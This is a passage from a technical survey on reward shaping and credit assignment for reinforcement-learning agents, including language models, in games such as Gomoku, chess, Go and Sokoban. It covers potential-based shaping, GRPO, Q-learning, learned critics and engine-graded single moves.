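If training stops a game early and the last position keeps its estimate, the agent can learn to stay in a good position until the turn limit instead of trying to win. Suppose an unfinished game counts as a failure, and on the last allowed turn the agent can choose either the same even-odds attack or a quiet move to a position with an estimate of 0.9. If finished games have potential zero and the unfinished one keeps 0.9, the attack earns 0.5 on average and the quiet move earns 0.9, both less the same starting amount.

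Some designers accept this risk. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps nonzero final potentials, giving up the guarantee so that the agent learns faster. It does this because, when the final potential is zero and the only reward is for reaching a goal, all games that miss the goal have the same total reward.

The same cancellation makes shaping useless in plain GRPO. Eight games from one opening share the same $\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping lowers all eight totals by the same amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. The advantages are unchanged, and a group of eight losses still produces no update. Potential differences can help only if the trainer assigns different credit to different turns of the same game.

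### Good and bad potentials

The theorem holds regardless of the potential's quality. A potential of random numbers preserves the best policy just as well as a strong engine does, but the two differ in how quickly the agent learns.

According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of each position under the best policy as the potential. A trainer who knew those values would already have solved the game, but a win estimate from an engine approximates them. With exact values and no discounting, the average reward is zero for the best move and negative for a worse one, by the amount that move lowers the chance of winning, so the agent needs to look only one turn ahead.

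If the potential is the position's value under the agent's current policy, the change in potential after a move equals that move's advantage. In the first section's example, where the position was worth 0.48, both the change and the advantage are +0.02 for the sound move and −0.08 for the weak one.

Evaluators also change during training, for example when the trainer upgrades an engine or retrains a judge. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds if the trainer records each position's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts that same number when the agent leaves. Suppose a position scores 0.6 on arrival, and a new version of the evaluator lowers it to 0.5 before the next turn. If the trainer subtracted 0.5 instead of 0.6, the agent would keep an extra 0.1 of reward. Their experiments used random potentials that never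 converged.

### Two players

In a two-player game, chess engines usually report the chance of winning for whoever moves next. After the agent's move, that is the opponent, so the trainer has to subtract the engine's number from 1. If the agent plays the weak move above, the engine reports 0.60 for the opponent, so the agent's chance is 0.40, a change of −0.08 from 0.48. A trainer who forgets to switch sides would compute $0.60 - 0.48 = +0.12$ for this move and only $0.50 - 0.48 = +0.02$ for the sound one, so training would favor the weak move.

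Each reward must also cover the opponent's reply. If it covers only the agent's own move, the rewards don't add up to the total change in the estimate over the game, because the estimate also changes when the opponent plays. Leaving out the reply makes no difference on average if the estimate is exact for the actual opponent. But an engine that assumes strong replies will lower its estimate when the agent sets a trap that this opponent would fall into, and the agent gets no credit when the trap works.

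When both players learn, each one's best policy depends on the other's, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. If the other players' policies stay fixed, they are effectively part of the rules, and the sum above shows that shaping subtracts the same amount from each of the remaining player's options. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result with a separate potential for each player, along with a converse like that of Ng and colleagues. A trainer can therefore shape only one player's rewards without changing the equilibria.

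Shaping can still change which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two learners. The first learner can take a safe branch with a reward of 9, or a risky one with a reward of 10 if both then choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the pair settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A helpful potential raised this to 100%, while a misleading one, which was highest for mismatched actions, lowered it to 0%, and the learners took the safe branch instead. They never settled on the mismatch, which isn't an equilibrium. But when Devlin and Kudenko gave bonuses for entering certain positions without subtracting anything afterwards, the learners did settle on the mismatch, with its reward of −10.

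This risk is smaller in Gomoku, chess and Go. Lu and colleagues note that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a given player's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium. Shaping therefore can't lead the players to an equilibrium that is worse for one of them. But training may stop well short of any equilibrium, and two equilibrium policies can get different results against a weak opponent. Freeciv has four players, but the single-player theorem applies because Liu and colleagues trained their agent against the game's built-in bots, which don't learn.

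### From comparisons to a potential

The Freeciv judge only compares positions, while a potential needs one number for each. Liu and colleagues calculate it from the judge's comparisons of a position $s$ with $M$ reference positions $r_1, \dots, r_M$ from nearby turns. If $p(s \succ r_j)$ is the judge's probability that $s$ will end better than $r_j$, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = \text{quantile}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(s \succ r_j)\right),$$

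where the quantile function reads off a score at that rank among the references' final scores, interpolating between neighbours. Suppose four references ended with 7, 15, 24 and 33 points, and the judge gives the position a 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 chance of doing better than each. The average is 0.6. A point 60% of the way up the list lies between 15 and 24, at about 22 points. The potential is thus a predicted final score rather than a win probability, and $R$ here means the actual final score.

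This potential can never exceed the best reference's score, so a fixed set of references would stop distinguishing between positions as the agent improved. Every four updates, Liu and colleagues propose new references from 40 recent games and two strong bot-played positions. They accept the new set only if its potentials have a rank correlation of at least 0.2 with the final scores of the next 40 games, both at turn 40 and at the last decision. They keep the references fixed within each update, so the changes in potential over each game still cancel.

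A good judge doesn't guarantee a good reward, because the reward also depends on the choice of references. In one full-game training run, replacing references that scored 7 to 33 with a set that scored 2 to 36 changed the trend in the agent's score from −0.06 to +0.06 points per iteration. In another run, the trend was positive with both sets. Two runs are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

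### How much of the credit comes from the result?

To give each turn its own credit, Liu and colleagues feed the potential into generalized advantage estimation, a standard method that adds up surprises. A surprise is the difference between what the evaluator expected and what it expects one turn later. Before the game ends there is no reward, so without discounting the surprise after turn $k$ is $\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$. At the last position $s_T$, the real score replaces the estimate, which gives a final surprise of $R - \Phi(s_T)$. The method multiplies a surprise by $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, for each turn that separates it from the turn being scored:

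$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\lambda^{k-t}\big(\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big) + \lambda^{T-t}\big(R-\Phi(s_T)\big).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the terms cancel as in the shaping theorem, leaving

$$\hat{A}_t = R - \Phi(s_t).$$

The potential is then only a baseline, an amount subtracted from the result that is the same for every action in the position. A baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

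$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\Phi(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a \mid s_t) = \Phi(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) = 0.$$

A good baseline reduces noise and a bad one adds it, but neither changes the goal. All the information about which action was better still comes from $R$.

At $\lambda = 0$, only the change in the win estimate after the current turn remains. This change ranks the moves in a position the same way as scoring the chosen move does. If the agent plays the weak move from the position worth 0.48 and still wins, that move gets $1 - 0.48 = +0.52$ at $\lambda = 1$ and −0.08 at $\lambda = 0$.

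Values in between mix the two, as is easier to see after collecting the terms for each position:

$$\hat{A}_t = \left[(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\lambda^{j-t-1}\Phi(s_j) + \lambda^{T-t}R\right] - \Phi(s_t).$$

The weights inside the brackets add up to 1, so the bracket is a weighted average of later estimates and the real result. Using later estimates in place of a result is called bootstrapping. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9 and say the final score remains the training target. The final score has a weight of 35% for a decision 10 turns before the end, but only 1.5% for one 40 turns before the end, where the evaluator supplies nearly all the rest.

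The shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this average. Multiplying undiscounted changes by powers of $\lambda$ creates the same mismatch as discounting by $\gamma$ while using the undiscounted change as the reward, and it leaves the same kind of extra term. For $\lambda$ below 1, the update is guaranteed to point, on average, towards a better final result only if $\Phi$ is the true value under the agent's current policy. Otherwise, the evaluator's errors enter the update through the estimates in the bracket.

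For full games, Liu and colleagues also mix the judge with simpler rewards, using a weight that depends on the turn. The judge's share is about 5% at turn 20, 50% at turn 35 and 95% at turn 50. One version averages the judge's potential with a potential based on the visible score. The result is also a potential, so it fits the formula above. The other version averages the judge's advantage with GRPO's advantage from the final score. In that version, the opening moves get most of their credit from the final score, even though they are the furthest from it.

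### A solver's score for one turn

Wang and colleagues combine a per-turn score with the result differently in CAST, their method for puzzle games. Their solver computes $N(s)$, the number of moves still needed to solve the puzzle from position $s$. The advantage of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \alpha\, h\big(N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is GRPO's advantage from the win or loss, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and $h$ compresses large values and rescales the scores across a batch. Before this rescaling, a move along a shortest solution scores +1, a wasted move in Rush Hour scores 0, and a harmful move scores less than 0.

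The shaping theorem does not apply to CAST, even though the drop in the number of remaining moves $N(s)$ is a potential difference with $\Phi(s) = -N(s)$. The theorem holds only if later turns offset the reward an earlier turn received. CAST adds each change to the advantage of its own turn and never adds up the later ones, so the changes don't cancel and the preference for the solver's move remains.

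Suppose a Sokoban player can take the shortest route, from which it currently wins 45% of the time, or step back and take a longer one, from which it wins 50%. The solver scores the first move +1 and the second −1. If about half of all rollouts win, GRPO divides the win reward by a standard deviation of 0.5, so the longer route's average advantage from winning is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 higher. The compression turns the solver's ±1 into ±0.88. If the rescaling leaves those values unchanged, weighting them by 0.1 gives the shortest route a lead of about 0.18, which outweighs the 0.10. Training therefore favors the move that currently wins less often. If the trainer had summed the changes in potential from each move through the end of the game, with a final potential of zero, both moves would have received the same total from the solver.

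The analysis by Wang and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. Under several assumptions, they prove that CAST maximizes the chance of winning minus a penalty for choosing actions that the solver considers unlikely. The agent therefore has two goals, to win and to imitate the solver. One assumption is that the solver's term ignores how an action changes which positions come later, where the offsetting rewards would occur. They cite the theorem of Ng and colleagues, but use it to relate two ways of writing the solver's reward, which doesn't show that winning remains the only goal.

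Even if the trainer added up the changes, the compression would keep them from cancelling out. Two moves that each bring the solution one step closer score 0.88 each, and one move that undoes both scores −1.44, so the agent would gain 0.32 by ending where it started. CAST avoids this loop because it scores each move only on its own change, and the backward move gets a negative score.

In Sokoban and Rush Hour, the goal of copying a perfect solver does not conflict with the goal of solving the puzzle in the long run, because an agent that copied the solver would solve every puzzle the solver can. The two goals conflict while the agent still can't follow the solver's route reliably, or when an approximate evaluator replaces the solver.

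## How does value-based learning use these rewards?

Value-based learning estimates the action value of each move, and the agent plays the move with the highest estimate. Wang's Gomoku system learns this way. The methods described so far instead turn rewards into advantages and adjust the policy directly. Several newer methods for language-model agents combine the two, learning values first and then using them to calculate advantages.

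### Q-learning on a four-position game

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action in each position. When the agent plays $a$ in position $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches position $s'$, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves a value in the table towards its target. The target, $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, is the reward just received plus the best value the table currently lists for the next position, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. Q-learning therefore bootstraps, because it updates one estimate using another. After the last move there is no next position, so the target is just $r$.

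One example is a game with four positions in a row. In each position, the agent can play a sound move or a blunder. A sound move leads to the next position, or wins the game if played in position 4, and a blunder loses at once. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and every entry starts at 0. The agent plays the winning line repeatedly, updating each entry as it goes.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for winning. In the first game, the values of the moves in positions 1 to 3 have a target of 0 and stay at 0, while the value of the move in position 4 rises to $0 + 0.5(1 - 0) = 0.5$. In the second game, that 0.5 becomes the target for the move in position 3, whose value rises to 0.25. The value for position 2 first changes in the third game, and the value for position 1 in the fourth.

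Now suppose an evaluator gives the four positions win estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The agent's reward for each move is the change in the estimate, and the final estimate is set to the game's result. Each sound move then earns 0.2, and all four entries rise to $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ in the first game.

| Values of the sound moves in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 | End-of-game reward | Change in win estimate |
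|---|---|---|
| After game 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| After game 2 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 |
| After game 3 | 0, 0.13, 0.50, 0.88 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.28, 0.18 |
| After game 4 | 0.06, 0.31, 0.69, 0.94 | 0.40, 0.39, 0.33, 0.19 |
| Eventually | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 |

With the end-of-game reward, the sound move and the blunder in position 1 have equal values in the table until the fourth game. In a game of 40 turns, it would take 40 games for their values to differ. With per-turn rewards, it takes one game. But the 0.1 that the first move gains in game 1 comes entirely from the evaluator, and the win still takes four games to affect the values in position 1.

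If the evaluator wrongly rates position 2 at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the value of the sound first move falls to −0.05 in the first game, below the untried blunder at 0. The next move then gets too much credit, because the estimate jumps from 0.1 to 0.6, and its value rises to 0.25. Q-learning's targets include later values, so the first move's value recovers to 0.05 the next time the agent plays it. CAST gives each move credit only for its own change in the estimate, so nothing would offset the mistake.

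Part of the delay comes from updating in the order of play. If the agent updated the same game from the last move to the first, the win would reach position 1 in a single pass.

### A different starting table

A trainer can get the same effect without a per-turn reward by changing the learner's initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two learners given the same sequence of moves. One starts with a table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, while the other starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives no bonus.

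The proof is by induction. Suppose that every entry has so far changed by the same amount for both learners. The learner without the bonus has an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in its target and an extra $\Phi(s)$ in its current value. Together these add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to its error, which equals the bonus that the other learner receives, so both make the same update. Because $\Phi(s)$ raises all the values in a position equally, the learners also choose moves in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between those values.

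In the four-position game, the trainer would give both moves in each position a starting value of 0.2 in position 1, 0.4 in position 2, 0.6 in position 3 and 0.8 in position 4, and reward only the win. In the first game, the value of the sound move in position 1 would go from 0.2 to $0.2 + 0.5(0.4 - 0.2) = 0.3$, the same rise of 0.1 as in the table.

In Q-learning, a potential built from win estimates serves as a first guess at the values, which actual results gradually overwrite. Wiewiora points out that when the task is to reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of positions and actions. With optimistic starting values and no randomness, it grows only polynomially.

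*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows on a 25 × 25 grid that shaping can lead the agent to try unnecessary moves even when the potential is each state's exact value. The best move then earns 0 and every other move earns less. If the agent's table of move values starts at 0, the best move still ties with the untried moves after the agent tries it, so the agent tries those too. Starting the table slightly below 0 avoids this, because the best move's value rises above the rest the first time the agent tries it.

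*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because two real learners rarely see the same sequence of moves. A learner that uses a neural network has no table to fill in, but its designer can add $\Phi(s)$ to the network's output, which changes the training error by the same amount as the bonus would.

### From a table to a network

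A Gomoku board has 225 points, each of them empty, black or white, which gives far more positions than any table could hold. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network that estimates action values from the position, so that similar positions get similar values. Their deep Q-network learns in a loop:

1. The agent usually plays the move with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one.
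2. It stores the position, the move, the reward and the next position in a memory.
3. It draws a random batch of stored turns and calculates the Q-learning target for each, using an earlier copy of the network's parameters.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the targets.

The memory lets the agent learn from each turn several times, and drawing from it at random breaks up runs of nearly identical positions. The network has one output per action, so a single evaluation gives the value of every action.

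Mnih and colleagues trained a deep Q-network for 10 million frames on each of seven Atari games, which had 4 to 18 actions. It beat all earlier learning methods on six games and an expert human on three. Its rewards were per-turn rewards, because the agent received 1 whenever the game's score rose and −1 whenever it fell.

### What the Gomoku system learns

Wang's three-layer deep Q-network reads the board and picks a strategy and a style of analysis, not a move. It has 52 strategies (such as a defensive counterattack) and 9 styles (such as causal or comparative reasoning) to choose from, which makes 468 combinations. The system puts the chosen pair into a prompt with the rules and the board, and a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, proposes a square. The language model then scores that square and its neighbours, and the system plays the highest-scoring legal square.

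A second prompted model acts as the evaluator. During the game it estimates each player's win rate, and these estimates are the network's rewards. Training never changes the language model, which runs on DeepSeek's servers. The network only learns which advice to give the language model for each board.

The reward therefore measures the network's choice only indirectly, because the same advice can lead the language model to choose different squares, and a strong move may not result from the advice. Data were also scarce because each move took 28 seconds. The system played only 1,046 games against itself, about two for each combination of strategy and analysis.

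Wang tested the system in eight games against AlphaZero, a program that learned by self-play, and counted how many steps it survived.

| Version | Average steps survived | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with three examples | 5 | very poor |
| Scoring of squares added, network untrained | 7 | poor |
| After 100 games of training | 9 | poor |
| After 500 games | 11 | average |
| After 1,000 games | 12 | average |

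If a step is one of the system's own moves, 5 is about the lowest possible score, because AlphaZero needs five stones to win. Surviving for 12 moves means the trained system blocked several threats, or at least forced AlphaZero to take longer. But surviving longer doesn't necessarily mean playing better, because a player who only blocks may last longer than one who attacks and still lose every game.

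That ambiguity matters more than usual here because the reward may favor long games. Wang does not state a discount factor. If it was 0, the network learned to predict the win estimate after its own choice. If it was close to 1, the network learned to predict the sum of the win estimates over the rest of the game, which grows with every turn. Either could produce the rise from 7 to 12. The improved human ratings suggest that play got better, but they are subjective. A match between the trained and untrained versions would have been more informative.

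The experiment also can't show whether the per-turn reward helped, because it had no run with only end-of-game rewards. Wang mentions rewards of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss when describing how programs like AlphaGo learn, but describes the network's own training only in terms of win rates. No one compared the evaluator's win rates with actual game results. General language models often evaluate chess positions poorly, so this evaluator may have been inaccurate too.

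### Values for whole turns

In Wang's system, a small network learns values and steers a fixed language model. To train the language model itself, researchers need values for the text it writes, and they have to decide whether to treat each token or each turn as an action.

As the four-position game shows, when the only reward comes at the end, one-step bootstrapping takes as many games as there are decisions to carry the result back to the first decision. A game of 40 turns with 2,000 tokens per turn has 40 decisions if each turn is an action and 80,000 if each token is. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that a deep Q-network that treated each token as an action never succeeded on the paper's tasks.

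Treating a turn as the action creates a different problem, because a program can't list every possible response to find the one with the highest value. ArCHer avoids the maximum. It trains one model to estimate $Q(s,a)$ for a complete response and another to estimate $V(s)$:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \approx \text{average of } Q(s,a) \text{ over responses sampled from the policy}.$$

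The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, then serves as the reward for the whole response, and an ordinary policy-gradient update makes the response's tokens more or less likely. The values influence the policy through this update, but the policy still selects the moves.

Zhou and colleagues compared ArCHer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that uses a critic and limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained GPT-2, a small model even at the time, to play Twenty Questions, in which the agent tries to guess a hidden word and loses a point for each turn without a correct guess. PPO needed more than 100,000 games to reach an average score of about −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. This version of PPO treated each token as an action and discarded its old games, whereas ArCHer reused them, so the hundredfold gap reflects both differences.

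In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of the turn more closely by running PPO with both kinds of critic. Their turn-level critic learns to predict the total discounted reward from each turn onwards. Before the last turn, the basic advantage is $\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which has the same form as the change in a win estimate. The table shows average rewards in Sokoban and in WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

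| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, token-level critic | PPO, turn-level critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3 billion parameters | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, 7 billion | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| WebShop, 3 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion, with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The turn-level critic clearly helped in Sokoban but only slightly in WebShop. It also made discounting usable. The best settings were a discount factor of 0.99 and $\lambda = 0.9$, applied once per turn. A factor of 0.99 leaves 90% of the final reward after ten turns, but applied per token it leaves about two billionths after 2,000 tokens, so Li and colleagues had to keep both settings at 1 when they counted in tokens.

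Critics seem to change their estimates mostly between turns rather than within them. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,048 rollouts of a search agent. In the median rollout, differences between turns made up 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values. This figure describes what one critic had learned in one training run, so it doesn't prove that the wording of a response rarely matters.

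Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine the two levels. VETTA's critic has one output for the value before each turn and another for the value before each token. The advantage of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

$$\hat{A}_{k,j} = \hat{A}^{\text{turn}}_k + \beta\left(\hat{A}^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \text{mean}_j\,\hat{A}^{\text{token}}_{k,j}\right).$$

Subtracting the mean moves credit between a turn's tokens without changing the turn's average credit. In VETTA's settings, every token in a turn shares the same later reward, so the subtraction also removes the game's result from the token part, which then depends only on the critic's value estimates for the text so far.

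In WebShop, the agent succeeded on 72.8% of tasks with the subtraction and 55.0% without it. Chen, Yang and colleagues also address an objection raised in DeepSeekMath, that a critic is about as large as the policy, by building theirs from only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. This smaller critic took 87% to 91% less computing time than a full-size one and gave higher success rates on both tasks they tried.

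The Sokoban test used 128 boards with one box each. The sparse reward was 10 for solving the puzzle. The dense reward added 1 for pushing the box onto the target and subtracted 0.1 for each step.

| Method | Solved, sparse reward | Solved, dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% |
| PPO, token-level critic | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| PPO, turn-level critic | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% |

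The turn-level critic again did much better than the token-level one, this time with a different model and separate code from Li and colleagues'. VETTA led the turn-level critic by about nine boards with the sparse reward and three with the dense one. Leads this small could be due to chance, because Chen, Yang and colleagues trained each method once per reward, and their margins of error cover only the variation between repeated tests of the same trained model.

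The dense reward is a weaker test of per-turn rewards than it appears. With a single box, pushing it onto the target solves the puzzle, so the agent gets the extra point only when it wins. Before then, the dense reward adds only the step cost, which doesn't measure how good a position is. GRPO's large gain may come from ranking solutions by length, or from differences between single training runs.

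### A learned critic and an outside evaluator

The critics in ArCHer, Turn-PPO and VETTA play the same role in the formulas as an engine, a solver or a judge would. But they learn from the agent's own games, so they differ in which positions they can evaluate and when in training they can do so.

A critic of this kind estimates the agent's own chances, which is what an advantage requires. Wang and colleagues' puzzle solver instead measures how far a perfect player would be from a solution. The critic also keeps learning from new results as the agent improves, so errors that those results contradict tend to shrink. A fixed outside evaluator makes the same errors throughout training.

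A learned critic needs some wins to train on before its predictions are useful. If the agent wins one game in 100, the critic has about ten wins in 1,000 games from which to learn what a winning position looks like. If the agent never wins, the critic correctly predicts 0 everywhere, every change in value is 0, and the agent learns nothing. An outside evaluator can distinguish a good loss from a bad one from the first game, because its estimates come from other players' games or from search.

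Zhang's survey puts critics and language-model judges in the same category of evidence. Both provide only a proxy for an action's effect unless someone has checked their estimates against what happens when play continues. The three critic papers above tested whether the agent improved, so none of them needed its critic to be accurate in that sense.

### Action values from final results alone

Value-based learning can work without bootstrapping. In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play DouDizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. They used the final result as the target for every move. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and no discounting, every move in a won game has a target of 1. In the four-position game, this would raise the estimated value of the sound first move to 0.5 after a single game.

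DouDizhu has 27,472 possible card combinations, so DouZero's network takes the move as an input along with the position. It can then use similar combinations to estimate the value of one it has rarely or never seen. Training on one server with four graphics cards, DouZero overtook DeltaDou, the strongest earlier program, in win rate within three days and in points within ten. After 30 days of training, it won 58.6% of its games against DeltaDou, and it ranked first among 344 programs on a public site.

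Zha and colleagues say they avoid bootstrapping because, when the only reward comes at the end, each estimate can't become accurate until the next one does, as in the four-position game. They also tried a version that bootstraps from the value of the next move played. It learned slightly more slowly, both per game and per hour, though they ran this comparison only once.

Final results are noisy targets. A bootstrapped target reduces the noise by drawing on many earlier games that passed through similar positions. DouZero overcomes the noise by playing a very large number of games, which is feasible because its small network can generate thousands of moves per second. Wang's Gomoku system plays far too slowly to do the same.

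## What happens when an engine grades single moves?

Wang's Gomoku system took its rewards from win estimates but still had to play whole games to reach new positions. Several teams that train language models on chess and Go instead take positions from a collection. They show the model one position, have an engine score the move it proposes, and go on to another position without playing out the game. The reward comes right after each move, so there is no credit to divide among turns.

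### A game that lasts one move

With GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same position, each with its own reasoning and move. In the first section's example, the engine scores the sound move 0.50 and the weak one 0.40. If six of eight attempts choose the sound move and two choose the weak one, the group's mean score is 0.475 and its standard deviation is about 0.043. Each attempt that chose the sound move then gets an advantage of +0.58, and each that chose the weak one gets −1.73.

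The advantages would be the same if the weak move scored 0.49, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When a group has only two different scores, the size of the gap between them has no effect, so a difference of a hundredth of a win (or a small engine error) affects the update as much as a blunder does.

Over the whole collection of positions $D$, this training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{Q}(s,a)\right],$$

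where $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the engine's estimate after move $a$. As with any reward for the chosen move alone, the best policy plays the engine's top-rated move in every position, which is one step of improvement on the continuation player who is assumed to finish the game.

In a real game, however, the agent has to play the later moves itself. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if five exact moves follow. An engine whose search finds all five rates the sacrifice highly, but an agent that finds each of them 70% of the time completes the sequence in only 17% of games. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, defend single-move training on the ground that Stockfish, searching to a depth of 20, already takes many later moves into account. It does, but it assumes the moves Stockfish would play, which the agent may not find. Their more practical reason is that they lacked the computing resources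 to train over many moves.

Hwang and colleagues describe the method as a form of knowledge distillation, in which a strong model's judgements train a weaker one. The language model writes its own reasoning and picks its own move, and the engine grades only the move. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to reproduce a given answer.

### Chess-R1: graded moves against exact matches

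Hwang and colleagues trained three models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt contained the position and a list of the legal moves. Each model saw each position once and attempted it eight times, making 153,600 moves in total. That is only as many moves as in 3,840 games of 40 turns, or about ten of the 400-game comparisons in the first section.

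The researchers tried two rewards. The graded reward was the win estimate that Ruoss and colleagues' chess network gave the chosen move. The "sparse" reward was 1 if the move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. Both versions added small bonuses for correct formatting and for writing in English. The researchers tested on 10,000 other puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution.

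The graded reward generally did better than the sparse one. With the sparse reward, the 3-billion and 8-billion models failed completely, and a published sample from the larger one is a string of unrelated words. Models trained with the graded reward also beat versions that had learned the best moves by supervised fine-tuning. But every model levelled off at or below 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, while the network that graded their moves solves 95.4%.

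The sparse reward probably failed because the models so rarely found the solution. On 100,000 similar positions in *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model chose the solution move in 5.7% of attempts before training, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 8.9%. If every puzzle were equally hard, about 62% and 47% of groups of eight attempts would contain no solution. The true shares must be higher, because successes are concentrated on easy puzzles. When a group contains no solution, the model can learn only how to format its answer from the sparse reward, whereas a graded reward still distinguishes poor moves from terrible ones.

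The experiment compared graded and ungraded feedback from an evaluator. Both rewards arrive immediately after the move, and both require someone to know the best move in advance. An agent rewarded by the result of a game has a different problem, because it gets one noisy reward for all its turns. The experiment had no end-of-game reward, so it does not show that per-turn rewards work better. The same limit applies to the other reward comparisons below.

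Zhang and colleagues address the shortage of successes with Verbalized Action Masking, which lists the allowed moves in the prompt. If none of the eight attempts finds the engine's top move, the trainer deletes the moves already tried from the list and asks again, for up to four rounds. Both model sizes solved more puzzles with this method than with plain GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model did better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. The reward was the same with and without the method, so some poor results that seem to come from a weak reward may instead come from the model repeatedly trying the same few moves.

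### What number should the engine give?

Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways to turn Stockfish's output into a grade: the win rate, the expected score (which counts a draw as half a win) and a rank reward, which orders the legal moves from best to worst and spaces them evenly from 1 to 0. The table shows the grades each would give in a made-up position with five legal moves, using the refitted Stockfish curve from the section on win estimates.

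| Engine's score after the move | Match with best move | Win rate | Expected score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.00 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −3.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The win rate gives a safe draw almost the same reward as a certain loss. The rank reward can differ as much between two equally drawn moves as between a drawn move and one that loses a pawn. The expected score avoids both problems and produced the best learning curve of the three on puzzles.

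Hwang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that rewards based on win rate and on rank performed about equally well by the end of training, although the win-rate reward did better throughout training for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the "win rate" in Chess-R1 comes from the Lichess formula, which gives an even position 50% and so already behaves like an expected score.

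*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a tiered reward for Go. Its model, LoGos, names a move and estimates its own win rate after that move. KataGo ranks the moves and supplies the reference win rates.

| KataGo's rank for the move | Reward before deductions | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | up to 0.1 for a wrong win-rate estimate |
| 2–3 | 0.8 | the same, and up to 0.2 for falling short of the best move |
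| 4–10 | 0.6 | the same, and up to 0.2 for falling short of the best move |
| Outside the top 10 | 0.1 | none |
| Unreadable answer | 0 | none |

An error of $e$ in the win-rate estimate lowers the reward by $0.1 \times 10e/(1+10e)$, and playing a move whose win rate is $e$ below the best move's lowers it by twice as much. For example, if the model plays KataGo's second choice, which has a 50% win rate compared with 55% for the best move, and estimates its win rate at 60%, it loses 0.05 for the estimate and 0.07 for the move, and receives 0.68.

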